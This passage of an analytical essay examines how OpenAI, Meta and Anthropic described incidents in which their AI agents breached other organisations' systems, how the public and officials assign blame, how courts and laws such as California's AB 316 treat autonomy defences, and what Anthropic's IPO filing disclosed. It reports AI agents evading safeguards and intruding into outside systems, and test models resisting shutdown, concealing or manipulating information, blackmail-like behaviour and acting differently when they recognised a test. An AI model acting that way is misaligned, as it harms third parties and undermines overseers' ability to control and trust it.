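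Sources told The Information that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it had altered the victim's internal environment, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company during security testing*. Even if Meta's account of the cause is accurate, Meta chose the contractor, supplied the model, and learned of the breach only when the contractor told it, so it is unclear from its statement what Meta itself was checking.

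| Statement | Subject of the sentence about the harm | What the company admitted | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on Hugging Face, July 21 | "a combination of OpenAI models" | Safeguards deliberately off | Outside review and a technical report |
| OpenAI on Hugging Face, August 26 | Models and agents | Missing safeguards, early warnings missed | Tighter monitoring, with the largest training run still on hold |
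| OpenAI in Sydney, October 6 | "our models" | Breach "should not have happened", late notice | Government task force, promise of immediate notice |
| Meta, August 5 | The model, after "a misconfiguration by Irregular" gave it internet access | One of its models exploited a flaw | Investigation, promised retrospective |

None of these explanations relies on AGI. OpenAI's August account mentions it once, in a statement of the company's mission just before the admission that the incident "should never have occurred". The companies talked about capability and autonomy, which are related to AGI but much narrower, and they didn't always emphasise autonomy. Anthropic could have presented its software as acting on its own after three of its models entered real organisations' systems, but after reviewing 141,006 test runs, it reported no evidence that its models had pursued independent goals or deliberately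 tried to escape.

It can also be accurate to make a model the subject of a sentence, because nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. A better test of evasion is whether the company describes its own decisions alongside the model's actions. OpenAI does this at length in its August account and in one sentence in its July statement. Meta's account describes only the contractor's mistake alongside what its model did.

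### Whom people blame

Journalists wrote opposing headlines about the Hugging Face case. *OpenAI agent hacks startup by itself*, a collection of expert comments that Scimex published for the press, describes a system that "went rogue". A month later, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) opened by describing a company that "missed and failed to act on" the warning signs. If such descriptions shift blame, readers of the first headline should blame OpenAI less.

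Searches found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that showed people an AI company's account of an incident, varied how near-human the system sounded, and measured whom they blamed. Comparing reactions to the two headlines wouldn't isolate the effect of the description, because the Axios version also contains new facts about the company. Researchers would have to keep the facts identical and change only the description, for example "a software test accessed outside systems" against "an autonomous AI agent decided to access outside systems". With 400 people reading each version and a standard deviation of 1.5 points on a seven-point scale, a difference of about 0.2 points between the groups would be statistically significant.

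The wording of the question matters as much as the sample. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the autonomous description raises average blame for the model from 2 to 4 points and leaves blame for the company at 6. If the researchers had instead asked people to divide blame between the two, and people had done so in the same proportions, the company's share would have fallen from 75% to 60%. That result would seem to prove the critics' charge, even though people blamed the company as much as before. Researchers who ask only for shares can't tell whether people blame the company less or only blame the model more.

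Officials' reactions are the best evidence available, and they were unfavorable to the companies. Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman on September 9 about a campaign by "OpenAI's A.I. agents" to evade its safeguards, so he too described the agents as acting. He then accused the company of restricting independent audits and of releasing a newer model that was harder to audit. Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its documents. In Australia, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the company's delay. All of them treated the system as an agent but still demanded answers from OpenAI.

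Politicians have reasons that voters don't share for pursuing a company, since a company can testify and pay and a model can't. A voter who hears only that an AI went rogue might conclude that nobody could have prevented it. Opinion polls on attitudes to AI don't show whether voters would hold a company or its product responsible. For example, a JWS Research survey in August found that 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity.

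### What courts and regulators accept

Searches found no court or regulator that has accepted a system's autonomy as a defence. Air Canada made the best-known attempt after its website chatbot wrongly told a passenger that a bereavement discount was available after the trip. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. The chatbot was also nowhere near AGI, and someone might argue that a far more capable system should be treated differently.

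California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law has no exception for very capable systems, so a developer could not avoid it by proving that its model was AGI.

Defendants in California can still dispute whether the system caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or point to someone else's fault. Meta's sentence about Irregular would therefore help Meta more in a California court than any claim about what its model decided. OpenAI's description of the Hugging Face incident as "unprecedented" could support an argument that the harm was unforeseeable, although the warnings of late May would count heavily against that argument.

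Treating software as a decision-maker can even bring its developer into a lawsuit. Workday sells software that screens job applicants for employers. An applicant rejected by many of those employers sued Workday for discrimination. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because its software allegedly took part in deciding whom to reject. The applicant would have had a weaker case against Workday if the software had only sorted applications by rules the employers set. The judge did not rule on whether the allegations were true.

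The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers, an official confirmed to Reuters on September 30. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. The inquiry may end without a finding. But the law that the FTC enforces applies to people and businesses, so if the agency brings a case, the defendant will be a company or its staff, however the company describes its models.

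Companies can still escape responsibility for reasons unrelated to how intelligent a system is. The Next Web points out that the European Union's incident-reporting rules may not cover the model that did most of the work at Hugging Face. OpenAI built that model for internal research and never intended to release it. Legislators could close that gap by covering models in testing, without taking a position on AGI. TechRadar makes a version of the attention argument, saying that the fixation on AGI makes things harder for regulators, who should be making companies discuss liability. California's legislators addressed both subjects in 2025, when they passed AB 316 and a safety law for frontier models.

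### What Anthropic told its investors

A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must describe the risks to its business in a prospectus. Investors who lose money can sue if the description is misleading, so the prospectus is a useful check on what executives say elsewhere. According to The State of AI, a website that covers the industry, existential risk had for five years been "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss", but the company's officers and directors would have to sign the filing.

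Anthropic filed publicly for its IPO on October 26 and set a price range for its shares in November. It warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". According to NDTV Profit's *97 Pages Of Doom*, it reported that in tests its models had tried to resist shutdown, concealed or manipulated information, and shown "behavior resembling blackmail". Some models also behaved differently when they appeared to recognise a test. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words in the risk section of the October filing, more than four times as many as in the one Meta wrote for its own share sale. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, notes that the listed risks include Amodei's reputation.

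The length of a company's list of risks is a poor guide to whether the company believes they are likely, however. Listing a risk protects a company if investors later complain that they weren't warned, so lawyers have a reason to include anything that could conceivably happen. Jay Ritter, a University of Florida professor who studies share offerings, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

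The passages that journalists quote from Anthropic's filing are much vaguer than what its leaders say in public. In September, Amodei warned that AI might be able to direct enough agents to seize control of the whole internet within six to twelve months, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. That month Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the decade. In the quoted passages, Anthropic describes what systems "could" do without giving a date or a probability.

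The blogger Zvi writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and "in the passive voice". He thinks the company plays down the danger considerably to sound like a normal business. Mills calls the same risk factors the wildest in the history of share offerings. Both can be right, because the warnings are extreme for a prospectus but mild compared with Hubinger's.

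Two explanations fit this gap. Anthropic's leaders may exaggerate in public, where a mistaken forecast has few consequences for them, or its lawyers may have removed numbers that the leaders believe, because investors can sue over numbers in a prospectus. The filing doesn't show which is true. Jensen Huang's statements fit the same pattern. He said on an earnings call that AGI had arrived "for many tasks" but dropped the qualifier on X.

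Anthropic's account of autonomy bears more directly on the critics' charge. Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026) describes a draft that Reuters saw in September, in which Anthropic warned that customers and users might bring claims over what its agents do, and that the legal framework was uncertain. Anthropic also wrote in the draft that "autonomous capabilities could increase the potential for harm". Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reports that the company warned of legal risk that could be "significant and unpredictable". So when Anthropic had to tell investors how autonomy might affect them, it described a source of lawsuits. But a risk section covers only what might go wrong, so Anthropic would have had no reason to mention there that autonomy might also help it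 in court.

The filing may even make such a defence harder. In a passage quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, Anthropic wrote that "emergent capabilities may not be discovered until after a model has been deployed" and that this could lead to safety incidents. The warning helps the company against a shareholder who claims to have had none, but someone harmed by a Claude agent could quote it to show that Anthropic had foreseen the danger before it released the model.
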